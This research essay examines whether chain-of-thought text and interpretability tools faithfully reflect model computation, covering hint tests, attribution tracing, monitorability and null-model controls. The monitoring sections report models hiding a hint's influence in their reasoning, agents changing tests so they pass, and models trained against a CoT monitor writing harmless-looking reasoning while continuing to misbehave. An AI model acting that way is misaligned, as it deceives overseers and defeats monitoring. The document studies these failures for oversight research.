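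Sometimes the written reasoning is visibly incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later adds up the sides using 13. The final answer is right, but a person who followed the written steps would get it wrong, so the correction must have happened outside the text. An attentive reader can catch this gap without special tools. A CoT that omits a hint is harder to catch because the text may still be perfectly consistent.

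### How a model added 36 and 59

Hint tests show that something is missing from an explanation, but not what the model did instead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They replaced its neurons with transcoder features, which imitate a layer's calculation, and traced how those features affected one another. They found two paths running in parallel:

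1. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. This works like a lookup table that the model has memorised.

The two paths then combined. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

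The researchers asked the model to answer in one word and then explain briefly how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Children learn this method at school. The explanation is partly right, because the model did use 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the features showed an estimate of the total instead of the carrying it described.

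Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's method of adding and its explanation to how it learned each skill. Training adjusted its weights until it could add, by whatever method worked. It learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of their own methods in its training data. The explanation would have sounded just as sensible if the model had used another method.

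An intervention supports the researchers' account of the lookup feature. The same feature was active on a journal citation. To predict the year of publication, 1995, the model had to add the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

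This evidence is limited, because features of this kind only approximate the model. Lindsey and colleagues also found their tracing method satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from that quarter.

The model also explained its addition after answering, so the explanation was not a CoT and could not have affected the answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have used those words to work out the total, and the same explanation might have been much more accurate.

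Barez and colleagues describe another case from the same research in which the model did write its reasoning before its answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8 and arrived at 4. Tracing its features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

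### How many papers depend on CoT

Barez and colleagues also measured how often researchers treat CoT as an account of a model's reasoning. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to early June 2025, that mentioned CoT in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. The earliest dated from April 2024. They sorted the papers into five levels:

| Level | How the paper uses CoT | Share of papers |
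|---|---|---|
| L0 | Makes no claim that CoT makes a model interpretable | 63.1% together with L1 |
| L1 | Makes such a claim only in passing, for example in the introduction | |
| L2 | Shows the CoT to people as an explanation, but no method or argument depends on it | 15.2% |
| L3 | Has a method that depends on the CoT, such as finding a model's errors by reading it | 18.6% |
| L4 | Has an argument about safety or deployment that depends on it | 3.1% |

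The top two levels together account for 21.7% of the papers. By the survey's definition, a central claim in each of these papers would fail if the text did not reflect the model's computation. The share was higher in some sensitive fields, at 14 of 35 papers on medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. It was 3 of 13 in law and finance, but that is too few papers to support a firm conclusion. The monthly figures did not decline, even though evidence against the faithfulness of CoT had been accumulating since 2023.

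GPT-4o sorted the papers using up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each one, including the abstract, the conclusion and sentences that contained any of a list of words such as "interpretability". It was instructed to identify which of the paper's claims would become false if somebody proved that CoT does not reflect the computation. Papers without any of the listed words were assigned directly to L0.

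To check the results, the researchers labelled 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's on 80% of these papers. This is a loose standard because it counts L2 and L3 as a match, and the boundary between those levels decides whether a paper belongs in the 21.7%.

GPT-4o also placed ten papers in the top two levels that were rated lower in the human check, nine of them at L0. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o had placed about 22 of the sampled papers in those levels, so nearly half were rated lower. The true share could therefore be well below 21.7%, although correcting papers that GPT-4o placed too low would raise it.

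The definition of L3 is also broad. It includes methods that reward a model for correct reasoning steps or select training texts by the quality of their reasoning. Both could improve a model's answers even if the written reasoning did not describe the model's computation, so some L3 papers may depend less on faithful CoT than the label implies. The survey is still good evidence that the practice is common, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

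### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count every omission as unfaithfulness. A transformer does many things in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. A CoT might describe several real steps correctly and still fail the test because it doesn't mention the hint that the researchers planted.

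They first repeated the usual test on three small models with three kinds of hint: a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, the answer placed in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the answer. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, the CoT did not mention the hint.

They then applied other tests to the texts that had failed the hint test. One replaced the CoT with three dots, which changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one. Another trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer without a CoT changed. For one of the models, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Many of the texts that failed the hint test were therefore connected to the answer in some way.

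Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. For each question, they took the n reasoning texts that led to the hinted answer and counted the number c that mentioned the hint. The probability that at least one of k randomly chosen texts mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. For the hint about the professor, this probability came close to 0.9 for one model at k = 16. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For the metadata and the black squares, more attempts made little difference in the small models.

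The figure of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the texts mentioned the hint. If only 10 of 100 texts mention it, a reader who sees one text has a 10% chance of learning about the hint, while a reader who sees 16 has an 84% chance. The result shows that the model *can* mention the professor, which fits the idea that it leaves the hint out for brevity, but people usually read only one CoT and so usually miss the hint.

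Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives the prompt x and the reasoning text c. Let x_h be the prompt with the hint, and c_h a text that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

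The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added to the prompt and the old chain of thought is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the old prompt is kept and the new chain of thought replaces the old one. If the probability is 0.10 to begin with, 0.40 with the hint alone and 0.35 with the new chain of thought alone, the direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25.

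With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The texts carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning it, so they affected the answer and weren't just added after the decision. However, a persuasive rationalisation would give the same result, because the hint would change the argument and the argument would change the answer without the reader learning about the professor.

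The study used a model to judge whether a text mentioned the hint, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The main conclusions still held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only texts without any of the hint's words. They also repeated parts of the study on two larger models. Most texts still failed the hint test, but more attempts helped one of them, Qwen-3-32B, to mention all three kinds of hint.

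The two sides disagree mainly about how much a faithful explanation must include. Barez and colleagues require a CoT to give all the causes that were critical to the answer, but not to describe every internal calculation. In a hint test, the hint is critical by design, because without it the model would have answered differently. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the test prioritises a cause the researchers chose and doesn't measure whether the rest of the text is accurate. They claim only that leaving out a hint is not enough to prove a CoT unfaithful, not that all CoTs are faithful.

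Either view might be right, depending on what the reader wants to know. An explanation of why the model chose C instead of B has to mention the professor, but a text that never mentions him may still be a good account of which facts the model combined to support C.

A further objection is that people rationalise too, so faithfulness may be too high a standard for a model. Barez and colleagues answer that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a CoT without checking it. Researchers can also examine a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's brain.

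### Informative without being faithful

A CoT can be useful without being a full explanation. Developers now often use a second model, called a monitor, to check an AI agent's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. This concerns what somebody can find out from the text, and so differs from faithfulness, which is the match between the text and the computation.

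Suppose an agent has to fix a program that fails its tests. It writes that the bug is hard to find and that it will change the tests so that they always pass. This text may leave out the training examples that made the shortcut likely, and it may poorly explain how the model came up with the idea. But a monitor needs only the sentence about changing the tests to detect the cheating. Barez and colleagues accept this use of CoT, and cite work by Baker and others in which reasoning text revealed that agents were cheating on their tasks.

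When a model's chain of thought mentions a forbidden hint, the mention is worth acting on, but the absence of a mention is weaker evidence and doesn't show that the model ignored the hint. If a model uses the hint 100 times and mentions it 25 times, a monitor that looks for such mentions will catch 25 cases and miss 75.

CoT is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. Following a hint takes almost no working out, so a model can do it without mentioning the hint. A long calculation or a complicated plan produces intermediate results that the model has to put somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. This fits Lanham's results, in which the model relied on its reasoning much more for algebra than for easy science questions. The tests in which models acknowledged hints least often may therefore be a poor guide to harder tasks.

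Even when a model needs its chain of thought, a monitor may not learn everything from reading it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model behaved as it did from which steps it took. An agent might need to write out every step of a plan but not its reason for choosing that plan.

### What happens when training rewards good-looking reasoning

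If developers reward only correct answers, training preserves reasoning text that helps the model reach them. If they also reward the text for looking careful, honest or harmless, the model can score well either by changing how it solves the problem or by keeping its method and changing what it writes. Both can earn the same reward, because the reward depends on the text and the answer, not on the computation behind them. Changing only the text may also be easier to learn.

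According to Barez and colleagues, Baker's group made a chain-of-thought monitor part of the reward and found that the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave. This made the reasoning more reassuring to readers but less useful to them.

Developers can cause the same problem unintentionally. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several concerns from earlier work. One is that a grader might accidentally be shown the CoT. Another is that training that changes the style of a model's answers could also change its reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

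Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers who rely on hint tests of faithfulness may train models to mention hints. Such a model would score well by reporting the kind of clue that researchers plant, but might still leave out the influences that matter in ordinary use.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward for reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's output. The reward involves neither a monitor nor a judgement of how the text looks. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. However, reasoning can help a reader predict an answer well without describing how the model arrived at it.

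### Prospects for monitoring

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two indirect measures of how well chain-of-thought monitoring will work. The first is how capable a model is without writing any reasoning, because a model that can solve a problem this way has less need to reveal its steps. The second is how well a model can control what its reasoning contains, which would make it easier to keep something out of the text.

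Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without a CoT, and some changes in architecture improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, could increase a model's control over its reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, since a model that could reason silently might still write its steps down. It still expects models to become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' 2023 finding that larger models changed their answers less often after reasoning.

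In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from tests of unreleased models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

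## Whether the cases show a selection effect

Guided backpropagation, attention weights, neuron labels, sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and chains of thought all have readable output, and researchers found faults in the faithfulness of each. This is what one would expect if tools spread because they are legible, but researchers may have adopted them for other reasons. The argument for a selection effect has four steps:

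1. Tools differ in how legible and how faithful they are.
2. Authors, reviewers and users notice legibility first.
3. They test faithfulness late or not at all.
4. Legible tools therefore spread whether or not they are faithful.

The first step is easy to support, but the others need more evidence. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the comprehensibility of raw reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 at 3.46 on a five-point scale, and that of its summaries at 4.55. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that the raw text also took more mental effort to read than the alternatives. Faithfulness varies too. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) scored six tools by replacing words in a text and measuring the effect on a classifier. On one set of news posts, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.89.

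### How researchers evaluate new tools

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a model, published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative test. About 22% included a study with people, but fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

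*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports that 68 of the 181 papers with quantitative tests in Nauta and colleagues' review used plausibility as a criterion, more than used any of the other eleven criteria. Nauta and colleagues also list papers by technique, including papers that only applied or evaluated existing tools. They cite 62 papers for comparing explanations with domain knowledge, 31 for deleting or adding inputs step by step, and five for randomising the model's weights. Weight randomisation became well known only in 2018, so earlier papers could hardly have used it. Practice was also improving, in that the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence was falling, although the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

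These figures support the second and third steps for authors, but they provide little evidence about reviewers because the review covered only published papers. Finding out whether reviewers prefer legible tools would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a much larger collection of 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They found 253 that used terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those had tested explanations on people. That is 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher because the search missed papers that described their user studies only in the main text. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure to only 7%. The 22% in Nauta's review describes a different group of papers,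 those that introduced new methods at leading conferences.

Some of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether an output was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. These methods can favour readable output, but they cannot show whether an explanation is true of the model.

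A field can choose its tools for their appeal to people even if it rarely tests them on people, because authors look at a tool's output throughout its development. They keep the version that looks right, then pick the examples to print. A paper with striking heat maps and no participants has therefore still been through human selection, although nobody recorded it. Springenberg's group chose guided backpropagation by comparing pictures. A proper user study might even weaken the preference for appealing output, because people who did not build the tool could report that they found it confusing.

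Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe the "seductive allure of visualization", in which a vivid graphic makes people feel that they understand something, whether or not the graphic is accurate. One of their examples is a neuron that responds to images of random static. An algorithm that searches for the neuron's ideal input might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that excite the neuron. They value intuition as a source of hypotheses, but want those hypotheses to be falsifiable. They argue from case studies of saliency maps and single neurons, and do not measure how often tools spread because of their visual appeal.

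Researchers now test interpretability tools sooner after introducing them. Four years passed between guided backpropagation and the randomisation tests, and five between attention and the first tests of its weights as explanations. In 2023, OpenAI published a score with every neuron label, and the 2026 paper that introduced natural language autoencoders measured the false claims in their output. The third step therefore describes the older cases better than the recent ones, although an early score does not always measure faithfulness.

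### Do convincing explanations improve judgement?

A preference for legible explanations would do less damage if people could still tell when an answer was wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether they could. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

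There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw the answers presented in a different way:

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| R1's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
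| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The last column shows how often participants felt the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated one-sided arguments highest, which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written afterwards. They rated R1's own reasoning text lowest. That text may not have been faithful either, but it was at least part of the process that produced the answer. If users chose explanations by how helpful they seemed, they would pick the kind with the weakest connection to the model's computation.

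Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. R1's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but each group judged only 100 wrong answers, so the increase could easily be chance. Overall accuracy was higher with every kind of explanation than without one.

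Participants judged R1's answers less accurately when they found its reasoning helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and 55.8% of their judgements were correct, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found the reasoning unhelpful. Some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided the answer was right, so these figures do not prove that finding it helpful caused the errors.

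*Trust Me on This* (2026) found a similar mismatch when people compared pairs of answers from a system that looks up documents before it responds. People did not always place more trust in the objectively better answer in each pair. Showing sources raised trust the most, though only for factual and technical questions.

### What selection does to faithfulness

The effect of choosing by legibility depends on how the two traits are related across tools. A constructed model makes this precise. Suppose there are 100 tools, and each has a legibility L and a faithfulness F, both measured in standard deviations from the average and normally distributed. Let ρ be the correlation between them, so that

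F = ρL + √(1 − ρ²) · ε

where ε is random variation unrelated to L. The most legible of 100 tools will on average have L ≈ 2.5. Its expected faithfulness is therefore 2.5ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Expected faithfulness of the most legible tool | Chance that it is more faithful than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1.5 | 96% |
| 0.3 | +0.75 | 78% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.3 | −0.75 | 22% |
| −0.6 | −1.5 | 4% |

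If legibility and faithfulness are positively correlated, choosing by legibility gives a more faithful tool than choosing at random. If they are uncorrelated, it makes no difference to faithfulness, and only a negative correlation makes the choice worse than random. Readers can be misled even when there is no correlation, because the chosen tool is only average in faithfulness but has the clearest output, and people who take clarity as a sign of truth will trust it the most.

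The order of the choices also matters. Suppose the correlation is zero and a perfect test of faithfulness exists. If researchers first keep the ten most faithful tools and then pick the most legible of those, the chosen tool's expected faithfulness is about 1.7 and its expected legibility about 1.5. They lose some legibility but gain a lot of faithfulness.

Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between legibility and faithfulness, for interpretability tools in general, and estimating it from published tools could be misleading. If a tool needs to be either very legible or very faithful to get published, the less legible published tools will tend to be more faithful, even if the two traits are unrelated among all the tools that researchers tried.

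### Evidence that the traits rise together

Agarwal and colleagues warn that making explanations more plausible may cost faithfulness, which would suggest a negative correlation. Some experiments point the other way.

Lu and Ma asked GPT-4 to rank the words in a text by how much they supported its label, and used the ranking as a stand-in for an expert's explanation. GPT-4 did not look inside the classifiers. On two of the three datasets, they checked its rankings against those of one language researcher and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. They then compared the rankings with six tools, including Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over all orders of adding words, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. The table shows one of their faithfulness scores for BERT on the news posts, where higher is better:

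| Source of the ranking | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.69 |
| GPT-4's guess | 0.58 |
| Raw attention | 0.44 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 |

Shapley values and LIME were usually the most faithful tools, and Lu and Ma report that both shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on two sets of short texts. They conclude that a tool can aim for both plausibility and faithfulness. But the texts they used with BERT averaged about 7.4 words, so two random choices of four words would overlap by about 54%. The full word rankings were only weakly correlated with GPT-4's. Shapley values and LIME also work by changing the input, much as the faithfulness tests do, so the tests may favour them.

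GPT-4's own score is more informative, because GPT-4 guessed without examining the network and its guesses were still more faithful than four of the six tools. The guesses probably did well because the classifier mostly relied on the words a person would pick. They will fail when a model has learned something unexpected, which is when a developer most needs an explanation.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) also found a positive correlation in a small sample, this time between GPT-4o's ratings of plausibility and a measure of faithfulness based on swapping activations. However, it compared language models that explained their own answers. Larger models tended to write better explanations, so general ability could have raised both plausibility and faithfulness. The result therefore does not show that the more plausible of two tools is more faithful to the same network.

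Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, report that their tool did best on both readability and faithfulness. It finds named parts of an image, such as "yellow beak", and marks where they are and how much they affected the classification. ConEx scored better than eight saliency methods when the researchers deleted or added back the pixels that each method had marked. In another study, 58 people saw a highlighted part and had to match it to one of five concepts. They succeeded 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with an older tool called ACE and 34% with another called MCD. Yet MCD was more faithful than ACE in the deletion and insertion tests of concepts, so the tool that did better on the matching task was less faithful. MCD beat ACE on a different measure of readability, the share of concepts that people could recognise. ConEx shows that one tool can combine both traits, but three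 tools are too few to estimate a correlation.

### The case against plausibility as a criterion

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that researchers should stop choosing or training tools for plausibility, even if some plausible tools are faithful. One of its arguments is that a given explanation's plausibility depends on what people expect, while its faithfulness depends on what the model does, so neither is evidence about the other. This holds only if people's expectations are unrelated to the model's reasoning, and GPT-4's successful guesses suggest that they are sometimes closely related.

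A second argument is about accuracy. Suppose a model is right with probability a, a person working alone is right with probability h, and the person accepts the model's answer with probability q. If plausible explanations are equally common for right and wrong answers, the person accepts both kinds equally often, and the accuracy of the two together is

qa + (1 − q)h

This is an average of a and h, so it can never be higher than the better of the two. If the model is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, they cannot do better than 80% together. But suppose explanations look less plausible when the model is wrong, so that the person accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Accepted right answers then make up 72% of all cases. The person rejects the model's answer in 20% of all cases and gets 70% of those right, which adds 14%. Together they are right 86% of the time, more often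 than either alone.

The paper calls a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction misleading, though it can still be faithful if the model made its mistake for reasons that look sensible. Across 16 tools applied to brain scans, those with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. This is partly to be expected, because every tool explained the same predictions, and a tool that made all its explanations more plausible would also make those of wrong predictions more plausible. The five tools that scored highest on the paper's measure of faithfulness, which included guided backpropagation, showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a reliable test.

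Data from 35 neurosurgeons suggest that plausible maps influence experts. For each of 25 scans, they graded the tumour, saw the model's verdict with a heat map, and then made a final decision. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the maps' plausibility at 6.45 on average when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it didn't. But a surgeon who already agreed with the model would probably find its map more plausible. The analysis adjusted for each scan's difficulty but not for the surgeon's first opinion.

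The paper still recommends considering plausibility after checking faithfulness, by looking for tools whose explanations become less plausible when the model is wrong. Current tools do poorly by this measure. One earlier study found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions on two medical tasks. Another found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

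### Other reasons why tools spread

A faithful explanation is of little use if nobody can understand it. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) argue that interpretability is a human-centred concept, so designers should begin with what people need. They recommend explanations that state why the model chose one answer over another, break the reasons into simple parts and include only the most relevant facts. In their view, most methods start from mathematical principles, and their designers ask only later whether people find them useful. That order is evidence against the second step, at least for tools such as Shapley values.

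Their own method shows that a readable explanation can have an exact meaning. It reports the weight of evidence,

log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

where e is a piece of evidence and h is a hypothesis. If people with flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without it, a fever adds log 2 in favour of flu. A reader can understand this number, and a researcher can check it. Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners who tried the method could use it to answer questions, though some struggled with prior probabilities. The group also mentions earlier findings that practitioners misunderstand interpretability tools and trust them too much.

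Low compute requirements are another reason people adopt a tool. Attention weights and chains of thought require no computation beyond producing the model's output. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) needed saliency maps for the training method in *Saliency-R1*, so they designed a way to compute them without extra passes through the network. They accepted that these maps might be less faithful than those from slower methods.

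A tool can also spread because it helps people build better models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that Zeiler and Fergus used their attribution method, DeconvNet, to find the best image classifier of its time. DeconvNet does not compute a true gradient, so a tool can help people improve a model without faithfully explaining its decisions. Potts also concedes that interpretability had no clear success story in AI safety by August 2025.

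### The six cases compared

| Tool | What made its output readable | Decisive test | Surviving use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | A rule that keeps only positive signals | Randomising the weights; comparing classes | Comparing the textures that networks pick up |
| Attention weights | Shares that add up to one | Changing or erasing weights | Tracing where a head gets its information |
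| Neuron labels | Short phrases based on top examples | Looking for false predictions and omissions | First guesses about a neuron |
| Sparse autoencoders | A penalty or limit on active features | Random networks and partly random dictionaries | Suggesting hypotheses |
| Natural language autoencoders | Practice on summaries written by a language model | Checking claims against the input | Leads for an audit |
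| Chain of thought | Learning from human writing | Planted hints | Monitoring, especially on hard tasks |

Guided backpropagation fits the four steps best, because researchers chose it for its clearer pictures. Sparse autoencoders fit fairly well, since their readable features helped persuade researchers to study features instead of neurons, although theories about superposition mattered too. Attention and chain of thought fit less well. Researchers adopted both because they improved the models' output, and only later began to read them as explanations, so readability influenced how people used them more than whether they adopted them. Neuron labels and natural language autoencoders had to be readable to serve their purpose, so their designers made them readable from the start.

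The correlation between legibility and faithfulness also seems to differ across the cases. In guided backpropagation, the step that cleaned up the picture also removed part of the true gradient, so it made the picture more legible but less faithful. The same can happen when developers reward a chain of thought for looking harmless. For sparse autoencoders, legibility and faithfulness look only loosely related, because features from random networks can be almost as easy to label as features from trained ones. The same goes for natural language autoencoders, which wrote fluently even after training on false summaries. For chain of thought, the correlation may be positive on hard problems, where the model has to write down steps it needs.

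None of this gives a value for ρ. The six tools are not a fair sample, because they are well known partly for the criticism they attracted. A better test would be to measure the plausibility and faithfulness of a large set of tools, including unpopular ones, on models whose workings the researchers know, and see which trait better predicts how widely people use each tool.

### Rewarding a model for human-like maps

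Developers can also apply the pressure to the model and leave the tool unchanged. Gong and colleagues trained a model that answers questions about images, using 8,080 questions with a box drawn around the part of each image that mattered. Besides rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, the model received

reward = saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole image

The saliency map shows how much each part of the image contributed to the answer through the model's written reasoning. If a quarter of the saliency falls inside the box, this reward is 0.25.

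The share of saliency inside the box rose from 19.3% in the original model to 30.1%. Similar training without the saliency reward reached 25.3%, so the reward accounted for a little under half of the gain. It also improved average performance on nine sets of questions by 1.5 points. The better answers suggest that the model learned to use the relevant parts of the images more. This is consistent with the argument against plausibility that training a model to have plausible maps may teach it to use better evidence without making the tool any better at explaining the model.

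However, Gong and colleagues treat a high share of saliency inside the box as a sign of faithful reasoning, when it measures agreement with the people who drew the boxes. Their maps count only direct, positive contributions from image patches. A model could therefore earn the reward while still using the background indirectly, for example by first copying information about it into patches inside the box. Pruthi's networks hid their use of pronouns in much the same way.

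Gong and colleagues tested whether deleting the highlighted pixels changed the model's output, and their maps did as well as or better than most competing methods. But they ran this test on a 3-billion-parameter model that had not been trained with the saliency reward. Repeating the test on the trained model, and also changing the background outside the boxes, would help show whether training had changed what the model used or only what the map showed.

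## Control tests on random models and rival explanations

Readable output can come from the data, the tool or the person judging it, even when the network has learned nothing relevant. A null model helps to separate these sources. It is a comparison case that lacks what the tool is meant to find, such as a network with random weights. Researchers run it and the real network through the same procedure, including any human or automated judging, and report the difference. If judges find 70% of a trained network's features meaningful and 65% of a random network's, only the 5-point gap is evidence of learning.

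### The salmon in the scanner

The best-known null test comes from brain imaging. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it which emotion each person was feeling. They tested each voxel (a small volume of the scan) for a change in signal while they showed the photographs. They found a cluster of "active" voxels measuring 81 mm³ in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

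The cause was the number of tests, since a typical scan has about 130,000 voxels and about 130 of them will pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for this, no active voxels remained, even at lenient thresholds. All the major software packages offered such corrections, yet about a quarter of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not use one.

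*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It collects examples involving saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and probes (simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations). Two approaches that rely on interventions have also produced explanations for random networks. One searches for a circuit (a small part of the network that produces a behaviour), and the other matches activations to the steps of a simple algorithm.

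In the paper's own experiments, probes at every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than chance. But probes also worked on 20 copies of BERT with random weights, and those on the trained network did not do statistically significantly better at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can probably learn for itself that "awful" appears in negative reviews.

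The test calculates

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks and n is how many of them score at least as high as the trained one. With B = 20, a trained network that beats them all gets 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If a single random network matches it, p rises to 2/21 ≈ 0.095. The result therefore does not prove that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment, and the later layers did show a growing lead. Other findings survived the test. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks in BERT's middle layers, and probes for the location of places did so in the last layers of a small Pythia model.

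### Explanations as estimates

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. They would also report how much it changes with different data or random seeds, and which rival explanations they have ruled out. For example, if they claimed that 200 neurons control verb agreement, they would report the range of results from repeated samples of sentences and the results for random sets of 200 neurons.

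*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to the objection that these failures are faults in particular tools, which better tools will fix. It argues that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. It also argues that null tests take little compute, since some need only a single extra run of the network. They take more for tools that need training themselves. Testing sparse autoencoders on 20 null networks, for instance, would require training 20 new autoencoders.

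### Choosing the null

A good null lacks the claimed finding but otherwise resembles the real case as closely as possible. Different nulls rule out different alternatives:

| Null | What a clear difference rules out |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The data and architecture alone produce the finding |
| Random weights, but trained token embeddings | The finding was already in the embeddings |
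| Training on shuffled labels | Any training on these inputs produces the finding |
| Random directions in activation space | Almost any direction would look as good |
| A cheap lookalike, such as an edge detector | The output only redraws the input |
| Labels swapped between units | The judge gives high scores whatever the label says |

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, reports that researchers typically use random concepts as the baseline when testing whether a tool has found meaningful ones.

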